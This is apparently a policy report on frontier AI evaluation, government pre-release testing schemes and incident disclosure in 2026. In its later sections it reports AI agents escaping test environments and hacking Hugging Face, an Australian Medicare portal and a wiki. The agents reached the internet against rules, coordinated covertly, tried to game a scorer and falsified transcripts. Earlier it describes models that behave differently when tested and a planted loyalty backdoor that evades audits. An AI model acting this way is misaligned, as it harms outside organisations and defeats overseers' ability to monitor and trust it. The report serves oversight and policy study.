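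The number of times a model says it is being tested is only a minimum count of the times it recognizes a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that a model may know it is being tested without saying so. The report also compares how often one developer's model made such remarks in safety tests and in real use. Outside tests of jailbreak resistance, the model made them about as often in both.

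The more important question is whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. The best evidence that it does comes from experiments, also cited by Li and colleagues, in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to recognising a test and safety-relevant behaviour changed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes measuring the effect by giving a model the same task in test-like and ordinary-looking settings. For example, if a model refused 99% of harmful requests in the test-like setting and 90% in the ordinary-looking one, the gap would be nine percentage points. The evaluator has to score responses in both settings by the same rule, or a change in scoring could look like a change in behaviour.

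A test can be informative even if the model is suspicious. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an artificial test environment. A model might be suspicious of any high-stakes task because people rarely give it such work. If it would be equally suspicious of a real request, the test still shows fairly well what it would do. The result is less reliable when the suspicion comes from clues that appear only in the test.

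### From the test to real use

Pre-release tests don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice, a problem the Safety Report calls the "evaluation gap." One cause is that models can recognize when they are being tested. Many benchmarks are also poor, or so easy that nearly all current models score close to the maximum, and tests miss risks that appear only when people use a model for something new.

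Companies also usually surround a deployed model with instructions, tools, memory and other software, which researchers call scaffolding. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) gives the example of two medical assistants built on the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the answer. The other makes the model first ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies. The second assistant behaves more safely, but evaluators could not tell the two apart by testing only the model.

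The format of the questions also affects a model's measured safety. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), scores differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats. A model could therefore meet or miss a regulator's 90% pass mark depending on the format used. Testers couldn't correct for this by adding a fixed amount to the scores, because the size of the gap varied between models.

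Developers can make tests more realistic with data that only they hold. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. They compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. Where a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, their method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those categories, the new method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts. In the simulated conversations, the new model also showed signs of treating the exchange as a test about as often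 as in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations.

The method also made some large errors. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It predicted that one kind of misbehaviour would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. At the actual rate, a test of 1,000 typical conversations would find no cases about 70% of the time.

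Replaying ordinary chats is also a poor way to look for catastrophic misuse, since few of them involve someone trying to build a weapon. Williams and colleagues say that traditional stress tests remain crucial for rare and severe risks. Outsiders can replay public collections of conversations, but the resulting predictions were weaker, and only OpenAI could check them against its private records.

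### What queries alone can miss

All these problems get worse when the examiner has only black-box access. Casper and colleagues argue that queries can prove a failure exists by producing it, but no finite number of queries can guarantee its absence without further assumptions. They use the example of sycophancy, the tendency to pander to a user's views. With queries alone, an examiner can only collect conversations in which the model treats conservatives and liberals alike. An examiner with white-box access could check whether the model's internal activity distinguishes the two groups at all. If it doesn't, the examiner has much stronger reason to think the model won't pander to either.

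Examiners with black-box access also cannot tell which part of a system prevented a harmful answer. The model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked the output. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief gets the model without the filter. Examiners who can train the model further can look for harmful abilities that its safety training suppressed but did not remove.

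*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026) supports part of this argument. It describes an experiment in which models were trained to favour a particular party's interests under certain conditions. Black-box methods, including an automated auditing tool called Petri, failed to detect this when the auditors didn't know which party to ask about. When the auditors knew both the party and the conditions, human reviewers saw the behaviour in 40% to 70% of conversations. But one ordinary model also gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time, so even these results were hard to interpret. The models were small, and a planted loyalty may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident. Still, the experiment suggests that auditors benefit from knowing what to look for, which they could learn from a company's training records.

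Black-box testing has an advantage over studying a company's description of its model, because the examiner observes the system itself. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* holds that black-box results are therefore guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, though more recent findings on test recognition and scaffolding make that claim look too strong. Casper and colleagues concede that white-box tools for reading a model's internal activity are imperfect, and that nobody yet knows how to apply the most thorough ones to large models.

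Most outside evaluations still rely on black-box access, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR had somewhat more access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. This would have helped METR measure what the model could do, but it did not make the time-horizon estimate reliable.

### The case for evaluations

Despite these limits, evaluations can give governments evidence that doesn't depend on a company's word. Epoch AI notes that sceptics suspected exaggeration when Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a major advance in cyber capability. A company can gain from making its product sound powerful, but AISI could check the claim with its own tasks. On expert-level challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden data, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. No model could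 complete tasks at that level before April 2025.

AISI could also run the same tests on a competitor's model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same result as the first version of Mythos Preview, so the risk was not confined to one developer. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a cyber catastrophe. That is consistent with AISI's results, since the simulated network had no defenders, unlike many real networks.

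Repeating a test over time can reveal a trend. AISI estimates the length of cyber task that models can complete with 80% reliability, and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. A government can use such figures to decide how quickly to strengthen its defences, even if nobody knows exactly how dangerous any one model is.

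Tests become less informative as models improve. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. AISI is now building harder simulations with active defences.

### What a score needs beside it

An alarming score can justify action with little else beside it. Once AISI had seen a model take over a simulated network, defenders had reason to prepare, even though the true success rate might have been 10% or 60%. A reassuring score needs much more support, because the model may be safe or the test may have missed something. Before officials treat a low score as evidence of safety, they need to know:

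- which version the testers examined, and what the developer has changed since;
- how much time, computing power and access the testers had, and whether performance was still improving when they stopped;
- how many attempts they made, how they scored them and what the transcripts show;
- whether the model behaves the same way in real use as in tests;
- what tools, safeguards and users the model will have after release;
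- what the developer has seen in internal use, including incidents and warnings from staff.

A good outside tester can supply the second and third items. The others depend mostly on the developer, and the last can change what a score means. For instance, if a company's logs show a model concealing misbehaviour, a clean result on an honesty test is much weaker evidence that the model is honest. So officials would still need information from inside the company even if tests improved.

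The registry that McKernon and colleagues propose would put some of this information in one place. Developers would record their evaluation methods and results alongside the model's computing power, training data, security standards and monitoring after release. They would have to confirm or update each entry twice a year, which may be too slow. In May, only a month after Mythos Preview was announced, AISI published results showing that a newer version completed twice as many attacks as the earlier one.

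## Government testing before release, by agreement and by law

AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, get models to test by agreement with developers, and neither can force a company to hand one over. In 2026, several members of Congress proposed legally requiring developers to provide their models for testing.

### What an agreement has to settle

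The developer and the institute have to agree on which version of the model the institute will test, how long it will have, and what access it will get, from ordinary queries to a version without safeguards. Developers keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so an early copy may be weaker than the released model, but waiting for a later one leaves little time for testing. The developer has more bargaining power over these terms because it can refuse testing.

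They also need to agree on what the institute may publish. AISI published its results on Mythos Preview in some detail. The American public record is less complete. Google and Microsoft agreed in early May 2026 to give the government early access to models through CAISI, but the announcement disappeared from the department's website within days, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. Its removal left outsiders unable to tell whether the agreements had lapsed.

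After a bad test result, an institute can warn the developer and the rest of the government, but the developer still decides whether to release the model. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, but no British law would have stopped it from releasing the model widely after AISI's test.

This weakness may also help explain why companies cooperate, since they have less to fear from scientists who can't fine them. In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (2024), Caputo, Belfield and colleagues judged that AISI's cooperative approach had been effective. They wanted AISI to continue its scientific work at arm's length from ministers, and left open whether a new regulator or existing bodies should regulate directly. The British government was developing a frontier AI bill at the time, but its *Artificial intelligence update* of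 September 2026 doesn't list one.

Congress has never formally authorised CAISI, which makes its position less secure than its agreements might suggest. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a House draft from June 2026 that would write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2029. Under the draft, CAISI would evaluate AI systems and write voluntary guidelines. A statute and a budget would make CAISI harder to abolish, but they wouldn't by themselves oblige any developer to give it access.

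### The European Commission and Mythos

In May 2026, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had by then held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos, the model that had started the debate over AI and cybersecurity, but still had no access to it. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the exchanges with Anthropic were good but it was too early to speculate about access. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access, he avoided the question.

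Both sets of talks depended on the company's consent, even though the EU's AI Act provides for the Commission to evaluate models itself. The Commission could therefore expect to examine the model whose developer wanted it examined, but not Mythos, which had caused the alarm. Only AISI had tested Mythos directly. European officials could read what AISI published, but they couldn't run their own tests, for instance on the kinds of network that European hospitals use.

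OpenAI's offer is weak evidence of how safe its model was, and Anthropic may have had decent reasons to hesitate. The Commission had not decided who would get access to OpenAI's model. Regnier named three candidates: the EU's cybersecurity agency, the AI Office and the department responsible for digital policy. When Politico asked how they would keep such access from falling into the wrong hands, he promised only that the Commission would take the necessary precautions, and a developer with a dangerous cyber model could reasonably want a better answer.

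The main problem with voluntary testing is that a company with something to hide could give the same reason, and a government that depends on consent could not tell whether it was sincere. The developers that agree to testing are probably the ones that need it least, and a country's access depends on its relations with each company. Britain, for example, had access to Mythos, while the EU did not, despite its far larger market and its AI law.

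### The American order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The framework would let a developer ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose trusted partners who would get it early.

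The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models the order covers, using a classified process that measures advanced cyber capabilities. The order would presumably not cover a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

The access period is "up to 30 days", so a developer that offered three days would also qualify. The period ends when the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, although some summaries of the order say it ends at public release. If those partners have the model for a month before the public does, the government could first see it two months before launch.

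Under the order, agencies can't use this section to require a company to get a license, preclearance or a permit before developing or releasing a new model.

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, finds that an earlier draft went further, allowing up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14. ITPro wrote that the draft could force developers to hand over their models, but The Washington Times (2026) reported that the draft, too, presented the scheme as voluntary.

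Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, attributes the decision to concern about American competitiveness. But a group of Republican politicians had written to Trump that month to demand government oversight and approval of potentially dangerous systems.

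On 3 August the administration announced that it had finished the framework on time. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that the administration had not disclosed what the document contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three developers most likely to face the tests, had reviewed a draft and sent in edits in late July, so they knew at least roughly what the framework involved while the public did not.

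### A voluntary test with a compulsory sequel

The order also leaves existing legal powers in place. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to direct Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

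Five Democratic senators described the episode in a letter of 4 August (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which the senators say officials later described as a narrow jailbreak finding. The department let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. OpenAI also limited public access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after talks with the administration.

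The senators acknowledged that the government may have had real security concerns, but objected that outsiders could not tell what standard it had applied. They asked the administration to explain, among other things, how it distinguishes an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, and whether a company gets notice, a chance to submit technical evidence and a right of appeal.

This makes the framework look less voluntary. A developer has no duty under the order, but if it declines a test or does badly in one, it could still lose access to its foreign customers overnight. That threat may persuade companies to cooperate, but it could also make them more careful about what they show the government, because no published rule limits what officials may do with an alarming result.

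### Compulsory versions in Congress

Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed two forms of compulsory access. He unveiled the first, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, in July 2026. It would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights, and the software needed to run them, at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. The bill (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or could after modification, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. This definition is much broader than the cyber test in Trump's order.

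Warner's bill would make the test compulsory, but the developer could ignore the guidance the NSA shares. The law firm King & Spalding points out in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) that the bill also has no procedure for disputes over test results and doesn't specify what happens if the NSA fails to finish in 21 days.

The penalty may also be too small. After a warning and seven days to comply, a developer that still withheld access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the NSA's guidance. At the minimum rate, 21 days would cost $2.1 million. A company just big enough to count as "large" under California's SB 53 takes in about $29 million in that time. A court could set a higher fine, but a developer in a close race might willingly pay the minimum.

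Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a stricter bill, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. They would have to do so again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

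| | Executive Order 14409 | Secure AI Development Act | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is access compulsory? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time for testing | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | At least 21 days before the model enters commerce | 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension |
| Dangers that bring a model in | Advanced cyber capabilities | Serious risks to national security, the economy, or public health and safety | Review covers cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats |
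| After a bad result | No consequence specified | Guidance the developer may ignore | Developer generally has to follow NSA recommendations before deployment |
| If the government is late | Order has no effect on release | Developer may release | Developer may deploy |

The American AI Security Act comes closest to giving the government a veto, since developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model. However, they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This protects companies from agency delays, but the strength of the review would then depend on the NSA's staffing. If four developers submitted models in the same month and the agency had enough people to test two, the other two could be released untested. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The NSA has the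 clearances, but its capacity to test frontier models at this pace is unproven.

Warner's second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, would have given an AI Safety Board 45 days' access to a model. On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate never voted on the bill, so the attempt doesn't show how it would have done in a vote.

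Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, are among the backers of a different bill, which Warner considered well-intentioned but too focused on reporting incidents after they happen. "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back", Warner told Reuters in an interview carried by The Straits Times (*'I'm not a doomer'*). He suggested British protocols as a possible template, but Britain's testing is voluntary, so copying it wouldn't make testing compulsory. Many Republicans were wary of any federal role. Representative Roger Williams of Texas wanted to avoid "too much government drama" and let companies compete first.

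Senate negotiators were working on another draft in September. It would have put a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By the day of Cruz's objection, hopes for that draft had faded too. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections. The American AI Security Act went to two House committees, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

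### What a delay costs

The usual objection to compulsory testing is that it slows American companies down while foreign rivals carry on. AISI's estimate from February 2026, that the length of cyber task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, allows a rough calculation of how much a rival could gain. If a rival improves at that rate and faces no review, the tasks its models can complete get longer by the following amounts:

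| Length of the wait | Growth in task length |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 7% |
| 30 days | 16% |
| 60 days | 34% |
| 90 days | 55% |

The 14 days that some companies wanted and the 30 days in the order are therefore not far apart, whereas the 90 days in the draft would be a serious handicap. Newer models have beaten the trend, which would make every figure somewhat higher. But a wait before release doesn't stop a developer from training its next model, and American competitors would face the same wait. The main losses would be sales and users, mostly to foreign developers, and whatever good the model would have done in the meantime.

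The senators who wrote to the administration reversed the competitiveness argument, saying that customers would move to Chinese models if the government could cut off American ones without notice. They cited the share price of a Chinese AI company under US trade restrictions, which roughly doubled after the June suspension. That is weak evidence, since many other things could have moved the price. Their general point is stronger, because a company can plan around a 30-day review with a known end date but couldn't have planned for losing two models worldwide within hours.

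Whether a guaranteed test is worth the wait depends on how often testers would find a danger the developer had missed or concealed. Suppose one covered model in 50 has such a danger and a month of testing catches it half the time. Then 99 reviews in 100 would find nothing new, and the remaining one would have to justify the scheme. It could do so if the danger were a pandemic, but not if the developer could ignore the finding or the government mistook the other 99 results for proof of safety.

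Early access to a model can help the government defend against cyberattacks even if it has no power over the release. If officials learn that a model can break into a common type of network, they can spend the month before release fixing that weakness. Trump's order takes this approach, with a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws and early access for partners who protect critical infrastructure. For biological risks, a test that can't delay a release gives the government little more than a warning, because nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in 30 days.

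### Models already in use inside the company

All of these schemes count the testing period back from when a model leaves the developer or enters wider use. By then, the developer may have been using the model internally for months to write code, run experiments or help build its successor. During that time, someone could steal the weights, or the model itself could cause damage.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network without being instructed to. The senators cited the breach as a reason for the federal government to act. However, a review tied to release would not have governed how OpenAI ran the evaluation, and the 21-day period in Warner's July bill would not have changed it.

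A pre-release review could even make this problem worse. If developers have to wait for the NSA before releasing a model but not before using it in-house, they have a reason to keep their strongest models internal for longer. They could still profit from those models by using them to improve weaker products that pass the review easily.

Lawmakers could start the testing period earlier, for example when a developer finishes training a model or first gives it to staff. The executive order allows this to a limited extent, since developers may approach the government about models still under development. But an early test examines a less finished model, so the government would have to test again before release, and it would need the developer to report when each stage began. Internal use would also continue after a 30-day test ended, so officials would need logs and incident records from the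 company to know what a model was doing in the fourth month.

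## What the 2026 incidents show about who knew what, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. That year AI agents also got into systems belonging to the Australian government and several other organisations while developers were training or testing the agents. The damage was far short of a catastrophe, but these cases left an unusually good record of when each party found out, which gives some evidence of how quickly governments would learn of something worse.

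| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the developer told those affected | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July, after warning signs from May onwards | 20 July; Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion | 16 July (the intrusion); 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
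| Three breaches during cyber evaluations (Anthropic) | From April; exact dates unknown | 24 July | 27 July; one organisation still not reached by 30 July | 30 July |
| Posts on a German wiki (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown; some staff reportedly knew for weeks | Unknown | 4 September |
| Breach during a test of Gemini (Google) | May | Unknown | Unknown | About 19 September |

Many of these dates come from the companies themselves. OpenAI set out the Hugging Face timeline in a technical report in August, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the company's own breaches. The Medicare dates have better support, because the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on them. The Gemini row is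 provisional because its two dates are approximate and the two between them are missing, so it can't show whether Google was unaware of the breach or slow to report it.

Press reports, including TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, put the delay between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email at 84 days. That count runs from 18 June, the date of the breach in America, to 10 September, the date of the email in Australia. In a single time zone, the delay was 83 days.

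### Not knowing and not telling

A government may hear nothing about an incident because the developer doesn't know about it or because the developer knows and doesn't disclose it, and these failures need different remedies.

Anthropic's breaches are the clearest case of incidents going unnoticed. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company whose test environments it was using, realised that Claude models had reached real systems. Anthropic checked only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. It began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found all three breaches by 24 July. The two victims it reached hadn't noticed either. The earliest breach therefore went unnoticed by Anthropic, Irregular and probably the victim for at least 85 days, counting from the end of April.

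OpenAI was also late to learn about the intrusion at Hugging Face, which Hugging Face detected itself and announced on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. It did not find evidence that its models were responsible until 20 July. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that someone had already alerted the FBI by the time OpenAI noticed.

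Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs before the intrusion into Hugging Face. In late May an internal team observed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a security alert led responders to a cyber evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A second alert on 5 July led them to a serious compromise of an internal software service, which they took offline. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the intrusion began four days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' communication at the time, and concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

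The Medicare case involved both failures. For almost eight weeks, OpenAI didn't know that an agent researching medical spending had got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Its security team found the breach in a review of billions of training and test runs, and recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI took another four weeks to tell the Australian government. Before it did, its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, and the breach did not come up, according to Guardian Australia reporting relayed by Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

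OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking could justify part of the delay, since a mistaken warning wastes the recipient's time. But Anthropic notified its victims three days after finding its breaches, and Australian officials confirmed the weakness in their portal within five days of getting OpenAI's email, including a weekend.

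The Australian government also lost time. OpenAI had emailed a mailbox meant for tips from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone found the message, during a daily check. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after it arrived, and the public five days after that. A reporting rule therefore also needs a recipient who reads reports promptly and knows whom to tell.

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as concluding that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". Kwon said OpenAI would now notify those affected immediately and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. He also supported mandatory reporting. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian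 inquiry* (2026) reports that he agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had already said the government's investigation would examine why its own systems missed the breach.

The wiki case may have been a failure to disclose from the start. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers, and that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. Fortune (2026) reports that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, which doesn't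 quite answer the claim about executives. It didn't say when it had learned of the posts.

According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI said in its defence that the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour by models. This defence has some merit, because models misbehave constantly in training and no regulator wants to hear about every instance. But a company that is unsure what to report can still tell a website's owner that its agents have been writing on the site. OpenAI promised to publish its own disclosure framework.

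### What a deadline can fix

A law requiring developers to notify those affected within three days of discovering a breach could have removed any delay beyond the third day after discovery. Three days is an arbitrary figure used for illustration, and actual laws set other limits.

| Incident | Days before the developer knew | Days from knowing to telling | Days the rule would have saved |
|---|---|---|---|
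| Hugging Face | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic's earliest breach | at least 85 | 3 | 0 |
| Medicare portal | up to 54 | at least 29 | at least 26 |

The rule would have helped only Australia, and even there most of the delay would have remained. Shortening the deadline to an hour would make little difference, because the deadline is counted only from when the developer finds something.

A deadline of this kind could discourage developers from looking for breaches. Anthropic and OpenAI found these breaches by searching old records. If each discovery brings a legal duty and bad publicity, companies have a reason to search less. Legislators could counter this by requiring regular reviews of test records, or by counting the deadline from when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the breach.

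They would also have to define "discovery". OpenAI's staff saw trouble on 27 June, found a serious internal compromise on 5 July and linked their models to Hugging Face on 20 July. Any of these dates might count, depending on the wording. A company could also argue that it hasn't discovered a breach until it has validated the facts, which would have excused most of the wait in the Medicare case.

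### What the companies disclosed, and on whose terms

OpenAI was fairly open once it had established its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. It published a first statement the next day and updated it a week later to say that the agents had also used four accounts on other services (OpenAI, 2026). The technical report that followed ran to 37 pages (Fortune, 2026) and included facts that made the company look bad, such as the advice to let the evaluation continue on 27 June. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models had kept attacking a company after recognising that the target was real.

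OpenAI also invited two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their access in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits, though the initial plan was for two days. They could read about 1,300 unredacted transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its estimate.

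OpenAI had said that its models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, found that the agents seemed instead to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They also established that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Outsiders could not have learned either finding from OpenAI's first announcement alone.

OpenAI set the terms of the inquiry, though, and limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their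 drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

The scope of the invited investigation excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes, and the earlier incidents in training. The findings therefore provide a good deal of evidence about what the agents did but very little about what OpenAI's staff knew. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of the decisions of 27 June and 5 July. METR has since argued for fuller independent investigations, which would look for causes in a model's training and check whether the developer's fixes address them. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that these could take weeks or months.

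### What each approach might have revealed

Nobody can rerun 2026 under different rules, so what follows are counterfactual judgements.

A pledge to report incidents would probably have revealed little. It could not have revealed breaches that the developer hadn't noticed. When OpenAI found the Medicare breach, it already had strong reasons to be open, since it was under intense scrutiny over Hugging Face and had invited outsiders to investigate, but it still waited four weeks to disclose the breach.

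A pre-release test would have missed the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release it. Testing of GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, gave some general warning, since METR had already found that the model cheated unusually often. But a test can't reveal a breach that hasn't happened yet. Testing can also cause breaches, and Anthropic's occurred during evaluations in Irregular's environments. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a public list of such accidents, notes that OpenAI disclosed two more in August from outside tests of its models, one of them involving the UK's AISI.

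A compulsory incident report would have helped most in the Medicare case, provided the law covered breaches in which nobody was hurt. A law that also covered near misses might have done more. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. If OpenAI had reported the internal compromise of 5 July and a regulator had immediately passed on a warning, Anthropic might have started about two weeks earlier. OpenAI might also have had to explain why it was safe to resume its evaluations on 7 July.

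Standing access to logs would have had the best chance of revealing the problem before it reached Hugging Face, but officials couldn't have read billions of runs, so they would have had to know where to look. The alerts and responders' notes would have been more useful, because the 27 June note was written two weeks before the intrusion. An official who read it might have asked why the evaluation was still running, or might have accepted the on-call staff's advice, as OpenAI did. By 5 July the case for stopping the evaluation was much stronger.

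The same access could have revealed the Medicare breach by 12 August. But the officials reading OpenAI's records would most likely have been American, and Australia would have benefited only if they had passed the information on.

Officials would also need logs that the models can't alter. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents could also read credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

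Regulators without standing access have to reconstruct events afterwards. In October Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, was still making enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI. It had contacted developers and their testing partners to find out what risk assessments and safeguards they'd had in place at the time.

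## Reporting duties and powers to demand documents in the EU and US states

Legislators can spare officials this kind of reconstruction by requiring developers to send certain information unprompted, such as a report on every serious incident, or by letting officials demand non-public documents. A reporting duty works even when officials don't suspect a problem, but it covers only what legislators anticipated. A power to demand documents can cover far more, provided that officials know enough to ask.

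The EU requires frontier AI developers to report information to its officials and also lets those officials demand documents. California and New York rely mainly on reporting duties. The US federal government set up a reporting scheme in 2023 and dropped it in 2025, so it now relies on general powers of investigation.

### What developers send to Brussels unasked

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, these duties apply to any frontier company that has used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees such models, grants a waiver. The threshold is a tenth of California's. A company must notify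 the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model, so officials may learn of the model before the public does.

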